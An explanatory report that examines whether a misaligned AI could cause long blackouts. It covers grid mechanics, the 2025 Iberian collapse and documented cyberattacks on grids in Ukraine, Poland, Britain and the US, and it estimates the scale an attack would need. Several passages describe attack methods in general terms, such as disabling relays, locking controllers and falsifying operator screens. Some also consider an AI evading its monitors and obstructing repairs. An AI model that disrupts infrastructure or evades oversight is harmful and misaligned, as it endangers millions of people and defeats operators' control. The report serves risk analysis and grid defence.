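# Could a misaligned AI disable power grids? Cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, drone strikes and grid defence

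## What is the claim, and how do power grids fail?

A power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that brings electricity to homes, hospitals, water works and factories. Grids sometimes fail because of storms, equipment faults or operating mistakes, and engineers usually restore power within hours or days. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could cause widespread blackouts that last for weeks or longer. It might do this by breaking into the computers that run the grid, sending drones to attack substations and lines, or causing a nuclear explosion high above the ground, which would produce electromagnetic fields that can damage electrical equipment. In one version, the AI cuts the power so that people cannot respond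 to a pandemic.

### Four conditions

Arguments about AI catastrophe often stay general. One complaint in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is that AI safety researchers describe loss of control over AI in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", reasoning from the nature of a hypothetical superintelligence and paying little attention to how real networks work. For power grids there is a simple remedy, because the claim holds only if four separate things are true:

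- The AI system is able to cause a large outage.
- It is able to keep the outage going while operators and repair crews try to end it.
- It has a reason to do so.
- The defences fail, both those around the AI system and those around the grid.

Each condition needs its own kind of evidence. Past attacks and engineering studies help show whether anyone can cause and prolong an outage, but not what goals an AI system has. The conditions also depend on one another, so multiplying four separately guessed probabilities would be misleading. For example, an AI system skilled enough to keep engineers from restoring a grid would probably also be good at evading the people who monitor it.

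Published forecasts tend not to separate the conditions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment from an anonymous respondent who expects that by 2030 the leading models will reliably complete tasks that take a human software engineer 40 to 80 hours. The respondent believes these tasks would include sophisticated, sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and thinks it quite likely that misalignment would occur and go unnoticed if developers continue as they are. This is one person's forecast, not the panel's finding. An AI that could complete long software tasks would also still be some way from being able to black out a city, because of how grids work.

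### An AI's own goals and people's use of AI

Much expert writing on AI and blackouts is about people using AI as a tool. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, separates "misuse risks", which arise from human decisions, from "accident risks" such as takeover by a misaligned AI. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, one of the few detailed studies, is about misuse. For Axios' *The Big One*, reporters asked seven former officials and security experts for their worst scenarios. Leon Panetta, a former US defense secretary, also feared misuse. He described adversaries using AI to penetrate sensitive systems, cut off power and perhaps disable the backup systems.

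Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, described to the same reporters a case that doesn't fit neatly under either heading, in which a state breaks into another country's critical systems, loses control of its AI agent and causes an outage by accident. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on why the agent did it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from "pure malfunctions", in which a system goes wrong. The difference affects how long the power stays off, because operators only have to repair the fault after a malfunction, whereas a misaligned AI with a reason to cut the power might keep interfering with the repair.

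Stix and colleagues also grade loss of control by how severe an event is and how hard it would be to stop. Their mildest grade, "deviation", covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, and their worst, "strict" loss of control, covers events such as human extinction. The middle grade, "bounded" loss of control, covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain. A blackout of several weeks across a large region would probably be bounded, since engineers could still end it, though with difficulty. It would rank higher only if something else made it worse, such as a pandemic at the same time.

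Evidence about human attackers only partly applies to a misaligned AI. It can show what an intrusion or a drone does to equipment, whoever sent it, but it is less useful for predicting whether an AI would hold back. Nakasone observed that states refrain from attacking the United States because they expect retaliation, and not only in cyberspace. An AI system may have no territory or population to threaten. This difference mattered in a crisis exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times at RAND, a US research organisation, and describe in *Infinite Potential*. Participants played members of the US National Security Council facing a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. One week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it, with control over robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. The responses that players preferred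 if they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI were incompatible with one another, and many players doubted that the government could respond effectively to a rogue AI at all. The scenario's designers took the AI's abilities as given and left its motives unknown, so the exercise is evidence about how governments might react, not about how likely such an attack is.

### How a grid works

Power stations generate electricity at moderate voltages. Transformers beside them raise it to hundreds of thousands of volts, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with a smaller current, which loses less energy as heat in the wires. Doubling the voltage cuts that loss to a quarter. Transmission lines carry the power across country to substations, where other transformers lower the voltage, and distribution lines take it along streets to customers. The large generators and the high-voltage transmission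 network together make up the bulk power system. A fault on a distribution line may cut power to a neighbourhood, but a blackout across a whole country involves a failure of the bulk power system.

Control room operators monitor the transmission network day and night through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a system that collects measurements from remote substations and sends back commands, such as opening a circuit breaker. SCADA is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, as distinct from the office IT that handles email and billing. OT also includes programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that directly operate machinery such as pumps and valves. An intruder who has reached only a utility's office network cannot switch off a line unless there is a path from there into the OT.

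Protection relays respond to short circuits because no operator could react fast enough. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker, often within a fraction of a second, when the reading crosses a set limit. Engineers then say that the line or generator has "tripped". The relay is designed to protect that one piece of equipment, regardless of whether the rest of the grid can do without it.

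Operators therefore plan for losses in advance. Under the N−1 rule, the grid must survive the sudden loss of any single large element, whether a power station, a line or a transformer. If N elements are in service, the remaining N−1 must be able to carry the load within their limits. After a loss, operators adjust generation and power flows until the grid meets the rule again, so the failure or sabotage of one power station should not cause a general blackout. The risk is greater when several elements fail before operators have time to adjust. This rarely happens by chance, but a storm, a software fault shared by many plants or a coordinated attack can cause it.

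### Why frequency falls when generation is lost

A working grid has to keep frequency and voltage steady. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines grid stability as the ability to keep both within safe limits through sudden changes such as a large generator outage.

Grids run on alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The heavy rotors in all the conventional power stations on a grid spin in step with this frequency. The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. When a power station stops supplying power, customers keep drawing as much as before, and the missing energy comes from the motion of the remaining rotors. The rotors slow down, and the frequency falls.

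How fast it falls at first depends on how much energy the rotors hold. At normal frequency f0 that energy is H × S. Here S is the total rated capacity of the generators running in step, and H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotors could supply that capacity by itself. Rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so a small frequency change Δf alters the stored energy by about 2 × H × S × Δf / f0. The rotors lose energy at a rate equal to the missing power, ΔP, which gives:

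rate of change of frequency = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds loses 3 gigawatts (GW) of generation, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. On a large grid, with S = 300 GW, the frequency begins to fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 300) = 0.0625 Hz per second. On a small grid, with S = 30 GW, it begins to fall at 0.625 Hz per second. At those starting rates, the frequency would fall by 1 Hz in 16 seconds on the large grid and in 1.6 seconds on the small one.

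The formula covers only the first moments. After that, automatic controls raise the output of the remaining power stations, and if the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers to restore the balance (load shedding). Those controls have some time to work in 16 seconds but very little in 1.6 seconds. This is one reason countries join their grids into large interconnections. It also explains why a region that breaks away from its interconnection, becoming an electrical "island", can be in trouble immediately. If the region was importing power or has just lost power stations, it must meet the whole shortage with energy from far fewer rotors.

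### A cascade: Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed shortly after 12:30 pm on 28 April 2025, a mild Monday. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), an account of the official investigation in the engineering magazine POWER. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts (MW) in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, a total about the size of the smaller grid in the example above. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts, led by two engineers from unaffected operators, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

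The event was a cascade, a chain of automatic disconnections in which each loss overloads or destabilises what remains. It started with too much voltage, whereas textbook cascades start with a shortage of power or an overloaded line. Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between lines and equipment in every cycle without doing any net work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which brings the voltage down.

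The sequence below, in local time, combines POWER's account with the media briefing for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and frequency swing back and forth in two episodes. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which calms the swings but raises the voltage. |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants in Spain lower their output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power. Voltage climbs. |
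| 12:32:57 | A transformer in southern Spain trips on high voltage and takes 355 MW of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW of solar generation trips. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar generation trips across several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | Relays open the alternating-current lines to France. |
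| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the Iberian system collapses. |

A Spanish rule drove the chain by requiring wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant reduced its output or tripped, it absorbed less reactive power or none, so the voltage rose further and reached the limit set on the next plant's relay. POWER reports that more than 2.5 GW of generation was lost in 78 seconds, roughly 8% of what the two countries were consuming.

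Several things that should have held the voltage down did not. Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, partly because staff had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage low. Some large conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than expected under the rules and faced no penalty for it. Spain also allowed its main network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in most of Europe, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. That left almost no margin between normal operation and forced disconnection, and at some plants the relays would trip below the required limit. The panel concluded that none of these weaknesses alone would have brought the system down.

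Load shedding worked as designed, but it is a remedy for falling frequency, and the panel found that it could not stop a fast cascade driven by high voltage. Disconnecting customers may even have pushed the voltage higher, since it lightens the load on the lines. More spinning mass would not have saved the system either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that, in simulations, Iberia fell out of step even with "significantly higher inertia values". The frequency formula describes how quickly a power shortage lowers the frequency, but on that day high voltage caused the shortage.

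By 12:33:21 the frequency had dropped to 48.0 Hz, according to ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025), and the opening of the alternating-current lines had left the peninsula almost electrically isolated. The direct-current link kept sending power to France for another three seconds, although the peninsula was already severely short of power. The separation protected the rest of the European grid. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that protective devices stopped the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into that grid, and that only a small area of France near the border briefly lost supply.

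No attacker was involved. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, ruled out a cyberattack in June 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported, though she also spoke of security weaknesses that could expose networks to future risks. The causes in the panel's report are matters of engineering and regulation. The small size of the first trip makes the claim about AI more worrying, since 355 MW is about 1% of the demand that disappeared half a minute later. But the grid was already in a dangerous state, and a panel with full access to the operators' data needed ten months to work out how it had got there. An attacker seeking the same result would have to recognise such a state beforehand or create one.

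### Black start

After a total blackout, operators have to restart the grid in stages, because most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. They begin with the few stations that can start unaided, often hydroelectric plants, in a procedure called a black start. Each of these plants energises a nearby line, supplies some customers, and then powers another station so that it can start. This creates separate powered areas, called islands, which grow until operators can match their frequencies and connect them.

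The early stages are delicate because even a small added load makes the frequency of a small island fall quickly. By the frequency formula, reconnecting 50 MW of customers to a 500 MW island with H = 4 seconds makes the frequency fall at 0.625 Hz per second, as fast as losing three large reactors on a 30 GW grid. If operators reconnect too much load at once, the island collapses and they have to start again.

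Spain and Portugal had to do only some of this, because their neighbours still had power. The first line from France was live again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco at 13:04. Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun black starts by about 13:30. POWER reports that several of the electrical islands in Spain failed, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring ones. Failures in the telephone systems of power stations and distribution companies also slowed the work. In Portugal, the two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed, and a line from Spain provided support from 18:36.

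Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at around 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours. Some homes can still be without power once the transmission grid is back. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00, more than 18 hours after the collapse.

That is a quick recovery for two whole countries, and it owed a good deal to help from France and Morocco. If a blackout also hit the neighbouring countries, black start would be the only way to restore power. In October 2026 Spain's competition regulator warned that the country's restoration process had never undergone a full test (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

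### Tripped and destroyed equipment

Spain and Portugal could recover within a day because the equipment they needed still worked. When relays disconnect a generator or transformer in time, it stays usable, and operators can bring it back in hours or days once they find a safe order for switching everything on. If someone destroys the equipment, recovery takes months or years because a crew must repair it or a factory must build a replacement. Large transformers in particular can take years to replace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

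GovAI's study makes the same distinction between routes to a catastrophic blackout: an attacker either physically damages critical equipment, or triggers a cascade and then sustains it. An AI system that could only trip equipment would have to do so repeatedly to extend a blackout from hours to weeks, against operators who by then knew they were under attack. If it could destroy enough equipment, a single attack could be enough, because the shortage of spare parts would prolong the blackout.

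## What have cyberattacks on power systems done so far?

Hackers have broken into power companies' computers many times but have rarely cut off anyone's electricity. The best-documented blackouts caused by hacking happened in Ukraine, in 2015, 2016 and 2022. More recently, attackers have sabotaged energy sites in Poland, forced a small British power station to close for four days and tampered with industrial controllers in the United States. Others have spent years inside American networks without doing visible damage. Investigators have generally blamed people for these attacks, usually hackers working for a state. To keep a region dark for weeks, a misaligned AI would have to do far more than these skilled human teams have done.

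### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian distribution companies. At the worst-hit company, they switched off 30 substations. About 230,000 consumers lost power for one to six hours. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a blackout.

The attackers had been inside the companies' office networks for at least six months. They got in by emailing staff infected attachments, then moved from there into the control rooms' SCADA systems. On the day of the attack, they used these systems to open circuit breakers, much as an operator would.

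The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They erased files, disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations, cut the emergency power in a control centre and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not get information. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Power was back the same day, but they needed months to get their remote controls fully working again.

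Customers lost at most 73 megawatt-hours of electricity, or 0.015% of what Ukraine used in a day. The attackers had targeted distribution companies, so the bulk power system kept running and the outages did not cascade.

Security researchers attributed the attack to Sandworm, a hacking group that US prosecutors later identified as a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The energy researcher Indra Overland argued in 2019 that Ukraine was a special case, with run-down infrastructure, widespread corruption, an ongoing war and historical ties that made it unusually easy for Russians to infiltrate. Ukraine's grid dates from the Soviet period and contains Russian parts, so the attackers probably knew the equipment well. But its age may also have helped the recovery, since crews could still operate it by hand.

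### Kyiv, December 2016

A year later, just before midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers opened all the circuit breakers at a transmission substation outside Kyiv. This cut about a fifth of the power the city was using at that hour. Staff switched to manual control and restored supply in just over an hour. Investigators again blamed Sandworm, which this time had used software written specifically to send commands to substation equipment. Researchers named the software Industroyer.

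The outage was shorter than the one in 2015, but a 2019 analysis by Dragos, a US industrial security company, suggested that the attack was much more serious than the demonstration it had first appeared to be. According to logs from the substation, the attackers wiped the computers staff used to monitor it an hour after opening the breakers. They then tried to disable four protection relays in a way that operators would not have noticed.

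Dragos concluded that the attackers were counting on staff to reconnect the station in a hurry, without being able to see its condition. With the relays disabled, a surge of current could have damaged equipment and injured engineers, and repairs might have taken weeks or months. This did not happen, because the attackers sent the relay commands to the wrong addresses. Staff may also have reconnected the station sooner than the attackers expected.

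Dragos inferred the attackers' intentions from the traces they left, so its conclusion is uncertain. If it is right, the attackers were trying to go from tripping equipment to destroying it. Their failure shows how many things have to go right in such an attack, but a more careful attacker could avoid that particular mistake.

### Ukraine at war, 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In April, Ukrainian authorities announced they had stopped an attack that used a new version of Industroyer against a regional energy company. The intruders had entered the company's network by February at the latest and had set the software to run on 8 April. Ukrainian officials said that about two million people could have lost power.

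A successful attack followed in October 2022, and the security company Mandiant made it public in November 2023. Sandworm had broken into a Ukrainian utility around June 2022 and may have had access to its SCADA system for up to three months. On 10 October it opened breakers at the utility's substations, the same day Russia fired a large wave of missiles at Ukrainian cities and power facilities. Two days later it wiped computers in the utility's office network. Mandiant did not name the utility or say how many people lost power or for how long.

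Missiles and drones have disrupted Ukraine's electricity supply far more than hackers have. In December 2026, during prolonged power cuts in Kyiv, pro-Russian hackers replaced the home page of the city's electricity distribution company with a propaganda image. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that Russian strikes had caused the power cuts and that residents relied on the website to cope with them.

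### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes the purpose of all the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson.

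At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged control and communication devices in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The distribution company lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. At the heat and power plant, the intruders had been in the network for a long time, stolen sensitive operational information and gained access to privileged accounts. When they tried to run software to destroy the plant's data, the plant's security software blocked them. The plant's customers kept their heating, and SecurityWeek reported that the attacks did not disrupt the electricity supply.

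The attackers got further at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. This attack took place on the same day, but CERT Polska did not make it public until August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Staff at first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, because maintenance work was under way. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the intruders had got in.

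CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the attack in detail. The intruders reached the plant through a wind farm they had already broken into, and explored the plant's network between 18 and 25 December. On the morning of the 29th they stopped several programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. The attackers also changed settings and passwords on other devices, apparently to delay repairs.

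Staff started to restore the plant at about 7:30 am, while the attackers were still in the network, where they stayed until shortly after 10. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded backup copies of their programs, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The attackers' presence did not prevent the repair, but they do not seem to have resisted it much. They appear to have finished by checking the results and destroying evidence. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep the power off might have gone on interfering.

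Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attacks overlapped heavily with those of a group that security companies call Berserk Bear or Static Tundra. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* links this group to a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. CERT Polska noted that nobody had publicly described destructive activity by the group before. The security company ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence, citing similarities to destructive software that Sandworm had used earlier. Dragos also named Sandworm.

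Both groups work for the Russian state, so the dispute has little effect on how Poland would respond. But it shows how hard attribution is, even when investigators can examine the damaged machines. A real government, like the players in the RAND exercise, might have to choose a response long before it knew whom to blame.

Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, told the Associated Press that he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country, according to SecurityWeek. A similar case occurred in Britain within months of the team's first report.

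### Attacks linked to Iran, 2026

In April 2026, seven US agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were tampering with PLCs connected directly to the internet. FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the warning as updated in July, lists local governments, water utilities and energy organisations among the victims. The agencies had been finding disrupted controllers since at least March, and they thought the campaign had escalated in response to hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel. Some of the internet addresses the FBI links to the group date back to January 2025.

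The hackers altered the programs on the controllers and falsified what operators saw on their screens. In some cases they disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could enter an unsafe state without warning. Some victims had their operations disrupted and lost money. A similar campaign that began in November 2023 had compromised at least 75 devices in the United States, and the agencies attributed it to a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

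Interfering with safety functions is more worrying than switching something off, because it could cause physical damage. But the agencies thought the hackers chose at least some of their targets because the devices were easy to reach. An attacker would need to control particular equipment in particular places to bring down a transmission grid, and exposed controllers at waterworks and town halls would not be much use for that.

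In July 2026, a cyberattack shut down a small British power station for four days. The Telegraph broke the story in August and blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian government. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government confirmed the incident but did not formally attribute it, and declined to identify the site. A spokesperson said that "at no point was there a risk to the wider energy system". The Financial Times described the station as a peaker plant, which runs only when demand is high. Many in Britain run for just a few hours a week.

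The statement is plausible, since operators plan for the sudden loss of much larger power stations. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* also reports that the four-day shutdown had no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Help Net Security that four days could be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. He thought it more important to find out how closely the plant was connected to the rest of the grid, and whether the attackers could have moved on to other sites. The authorities have not published how the attackers got in or how long they had access.

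### Intruders who wait

Some attackers break into a network and keep their access so that they can cause damage later, for example at the start of a war. This is called prepositioning. The hacking group best known for it is Volt Typhoon, which the United States says the Chinese government backs.

In 2023, US officials first accused China of hacking into military transport networks, water plants and power companies, potentially to sabotage the American response to an invasion of Taiwan (NBC Palm Springs, *US Says Chinese Cyber Spies Targeted Hospitals, Agencies and Military*, 2026). Officials argued that these targets had no legitimate intelligence value, so the most likely purpose was to prepare for sabotage. China denied the allegations.

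In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners said they had confirmed intrusions by Chinese state-sponsored hackers in the communications, energy, transport and water sectors (TSA, 2024). The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years, according to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The agencies believed that the hackers wanted to be in position for "disruptive or destructive cyberattacks" in a major crisis or conflict (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2024).

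The advisory described intruders prepositioning themselves on IT networks, from which they would still need a way into the operational technology (OT). In October 2026 Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, went further. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* reports him as saying that hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in critical infrastructure, including OT. He was speaking about infrastructure in general, so his remark does not establish that the intruders could operate any part of the grid.

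Removing them has proved difficult. The FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon was using in early 2024, and the group came to rely more on another one. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, Kapko (2026) reports that researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecoms company Lumen, found that the group could assemble a fresh chain of hijacked devices in under two minutes and kept each session to about four hours on average. The researchers had notified hundreds of victims, some of them in the energy sector, and warned that the count was incomplete. In *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the campaign had also affected utilities and Energy Department facilities.

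Hackers who break into a utility may be spying rather than planning sabotage, and outsiders may not be able to tell which until the hackers act. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, another Chinese group, which had targeted utilities along with federal agencies, banks and hospitals. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes the operation as espionage.

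Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, said in March 2026 that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but that hackers had probably already penetrated the IT networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting (McDonnell 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). He worried most about small municipal utilities that serve military bases, some of which have only one IT worker. By June, the acting head of CISA was calling major disruptions to infrastructure inevitable, and the government had shifted its strategy from preventing attacks towards recovering from them (Geller 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*).

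### Frequent access, rare outages

The public record has gaps. Mandiant described the Ukrainian outage of October 2022 more than a year after it happened, CERT Polska took seven months to disclose the attack on the smaller plant, and the public learned of the British shutdown from a newspaper. Other attacks have probably stayed secret or been mistaken for ordinary faults. A long blackout of a large region would be much harder to hide, so any unreported attacks are more likely to have been failed or minor than catastrophic.

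Rumours can make cyberattacks seem responsible for more blackouts than they are. When parts of Israel lost power on 26 November 2026, the national electricity company blamed a short circuit, and supply returned after about 20 minutes, according to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026). By the next day, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) had repeated a newspaper report of a cyberattack, while noting that nobody had confirmed it. Rodrigo Álvarez, a security specialist at ESET, told Semana's *Apagón mundial por un ciberataque* (2026) that most large blackouts have physical or operational causes. He said attacks on electricity companies usually affect office functions such as billing, and that going from there to controlling equipment and causing a blackout is much harder.

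Attackers spent months inside Ukrainian utilities and caused outages that lasted hours, where the duration is known. At the smaller Polish plant, attackers had access for eleven days and caused a brief stoppage that customers never noticed. Volt Typhoon has had access for years without causing any known blackout. The cyberattack that cut off the most people, in 2015, affected 230,000 consumers, while the accidental collapse in Spain and Portugal cut off more than 50 million people. When attackers cut the supply, staff restored it by operating equipment by hand. No hacker is known to have destroyed a large transformer or generator on a working grid.

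There are two main explanations for this. Causing a serious blackout with a cyberattack may be difficult, or states capable of it may have held back because they fear retaliation or are saving their access for a war. If restraint is the main reason, the record is a poor guide to what a misaligned AI would do, since it might not care about retaliation. If difficulty is the main reason, an AI would face the same obstacles, though it might be better at overcoming them.

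Ukraine provides the best evidence that cutting power by hacking is difficult. Russia has openly tried to cut the country's power since 2022, has little reason to spare the grid from hackers while bombing it, and has one of the most experienced hacking groups. Yet the publicly known outages its hackers have caused were brief or limited. This evidence is imperfect because Ukraine's defenders had years of practice and foreign help, and Russia may have put less effort into hacking once it could use missiles. Volt Typhoon has never publicly tested whether its access is enough to turn off the power, so nobody outside the group can tell how much of its restraint is a choice.

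## What would a cyberattack need to black out a region for a week?

The cyberattack that cut off the most people so far, in Ukraine in 2015, left them without electricity for at most six hours. Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a catastrophic attack on the US grid, one that does $100 billion of economic damage, would have to cut off about 100 million people for roughly a week. The research organisation GovAI published his study in July 2026.

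### The size of the gap

Van der Merwe puts this at four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Multiplying the number of people by the days they spend without power gives a rough check:

- US scenario: 100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days
- Ukraine, 2015: 230,000 consumers × 6 hours = 57,500 person-days

The ratio is about 12,000, but the Ukrainian figure could be too low or too high. Power companies count consumers, and one consumer may be a whole household. If each consumer stood for 2.5 people, the ratio would fall to about 4,900. However, six hours was the longest outage, and some consumers had power back after one hour. If the average was three hours, the ratio would double to about 24,000. The claim of four orders of magnitude is therefore roughly right.

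Accidental blackouts have come much closer to the US scenario. If all 50 million people in the Spanish and Portuguese blackout had gone without power until 07:00 the next morning, when the Spanish operator had restored almost all demand, the total would have been about 38 million person-days. The US scenario is 18 times larger than that. The real multiple is higher, because most people got their power back sooner.

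### Many targets at once

Van der Merwe considered both routes to a long blackout, damaging equipment and sustaining a cascade. A cascade alone would probably not cause a week-long blackout. Alvaro Cardenas, whose team studied the software that hackers used against Ukraine's grid, told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that an attack collapsing the whole grid would leave the country without power for several days. Spain and Portugal restored power in less than a day after their 2025 blackout.

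Van der Merwe thinks that on both routes, attackers are limited mainly by their capacity to run an operation that combines many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. He found no single narrow technical bottleneck, such as finding flaws in software.

To attack even one power company, attackers need to get into its network, understand its control equipment and predict how the grid will respond. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, expects a successful attack on the US grid to take months of planning, significant resources and a team with a broad range of expertise. To black out a region, attackers would have to do much of this work at many companies and stay hidden in all of them until they were ready.

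The risk of discovery grows quickly with the number of targets. Suppose defenders have a 2% chance of finding each intrusion before the attack, independently of the others. With 10 intrusions, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. With 100 intrusions, it is 87%. One discovery doesn't necessarily ruin the plan, since US officials still believe Chinese hackers are inside American infrastructure years after exposing Volt Typhoon. But a discovery lets defenders warn other companies and tell them what to look for.

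### Which attackers AI could help

Because the study is about misuse, van der Merwe asks which people AI might enable to carry out such an attack. Lower-skilled groups could not do it today. An AI system that enabled them to would probably also pose more serious risks in other fields, so its developer should already have had stronger reasons to act by then. He therefore doubts that the $100 billion scenario should trigger costly safeguards designed specifically against it.

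The most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack. AI could make it easier for them, but van der Merwe finds the effect on the overall risk unclear, because fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain these states outside active conflict. In January 2026, US Cyber Command reportedly used a cyberattack to turn the power off and on in Venezuela in support of the mission to capture Nicolás Maduro, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. Even if the report is right, that is very different from keeping a region dark for a week.

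Fear of retaliation might not restrain a misaligned AI, but van der Merwe's point about lower-skilled groups still applies to it. An AI that could coordinate attacks on hundreds of targets could probably also do serious harm in other ways, some of which might be worse than a blackout.

Van der Merwe thinks attacks that cause $10 billion of damage would be qualitatively easier, and that they may provide more useful thresholds for deciding when an AI system needs extra safeguards. If damage is proportional to person-days without power, such an attack would still cause about 70 million person-days of blackout, equivalent to 10 million people losing power for a week. That is about 1,200 times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015, and nearly twice the upper estimate for Spain and Portugal. This is only a rough estimate, because a long blackout may cost more per day than a short one as food spoils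 and backup generators run out of fuel.

One cyberattack has already caused damage on this scale, though it didn't cause a blackout. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage and halted the shipping company Maersk for a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*. It spread by itself between Windows computers with the same unpatched flaws, so the attackers didn't have to plan a separate attack on each company.

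Some estimates suggest that a $10 billion grid attack is more attainable. The security company Centrii considered a scenario where attackers compromise several battery storage units in Britain to unbalance the grid, and estimated that a single major incident could cost up to £10 billion. Mitchell (2026), in *UK battery storage faces major cyberattack risk, study*, reports that the company also estimates a 92% probability of a major attack on British battery storage within five years. There is very little history to support such a precise figure, and security companies have a commercial interest in the threat.

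### The Lloyd's scenario

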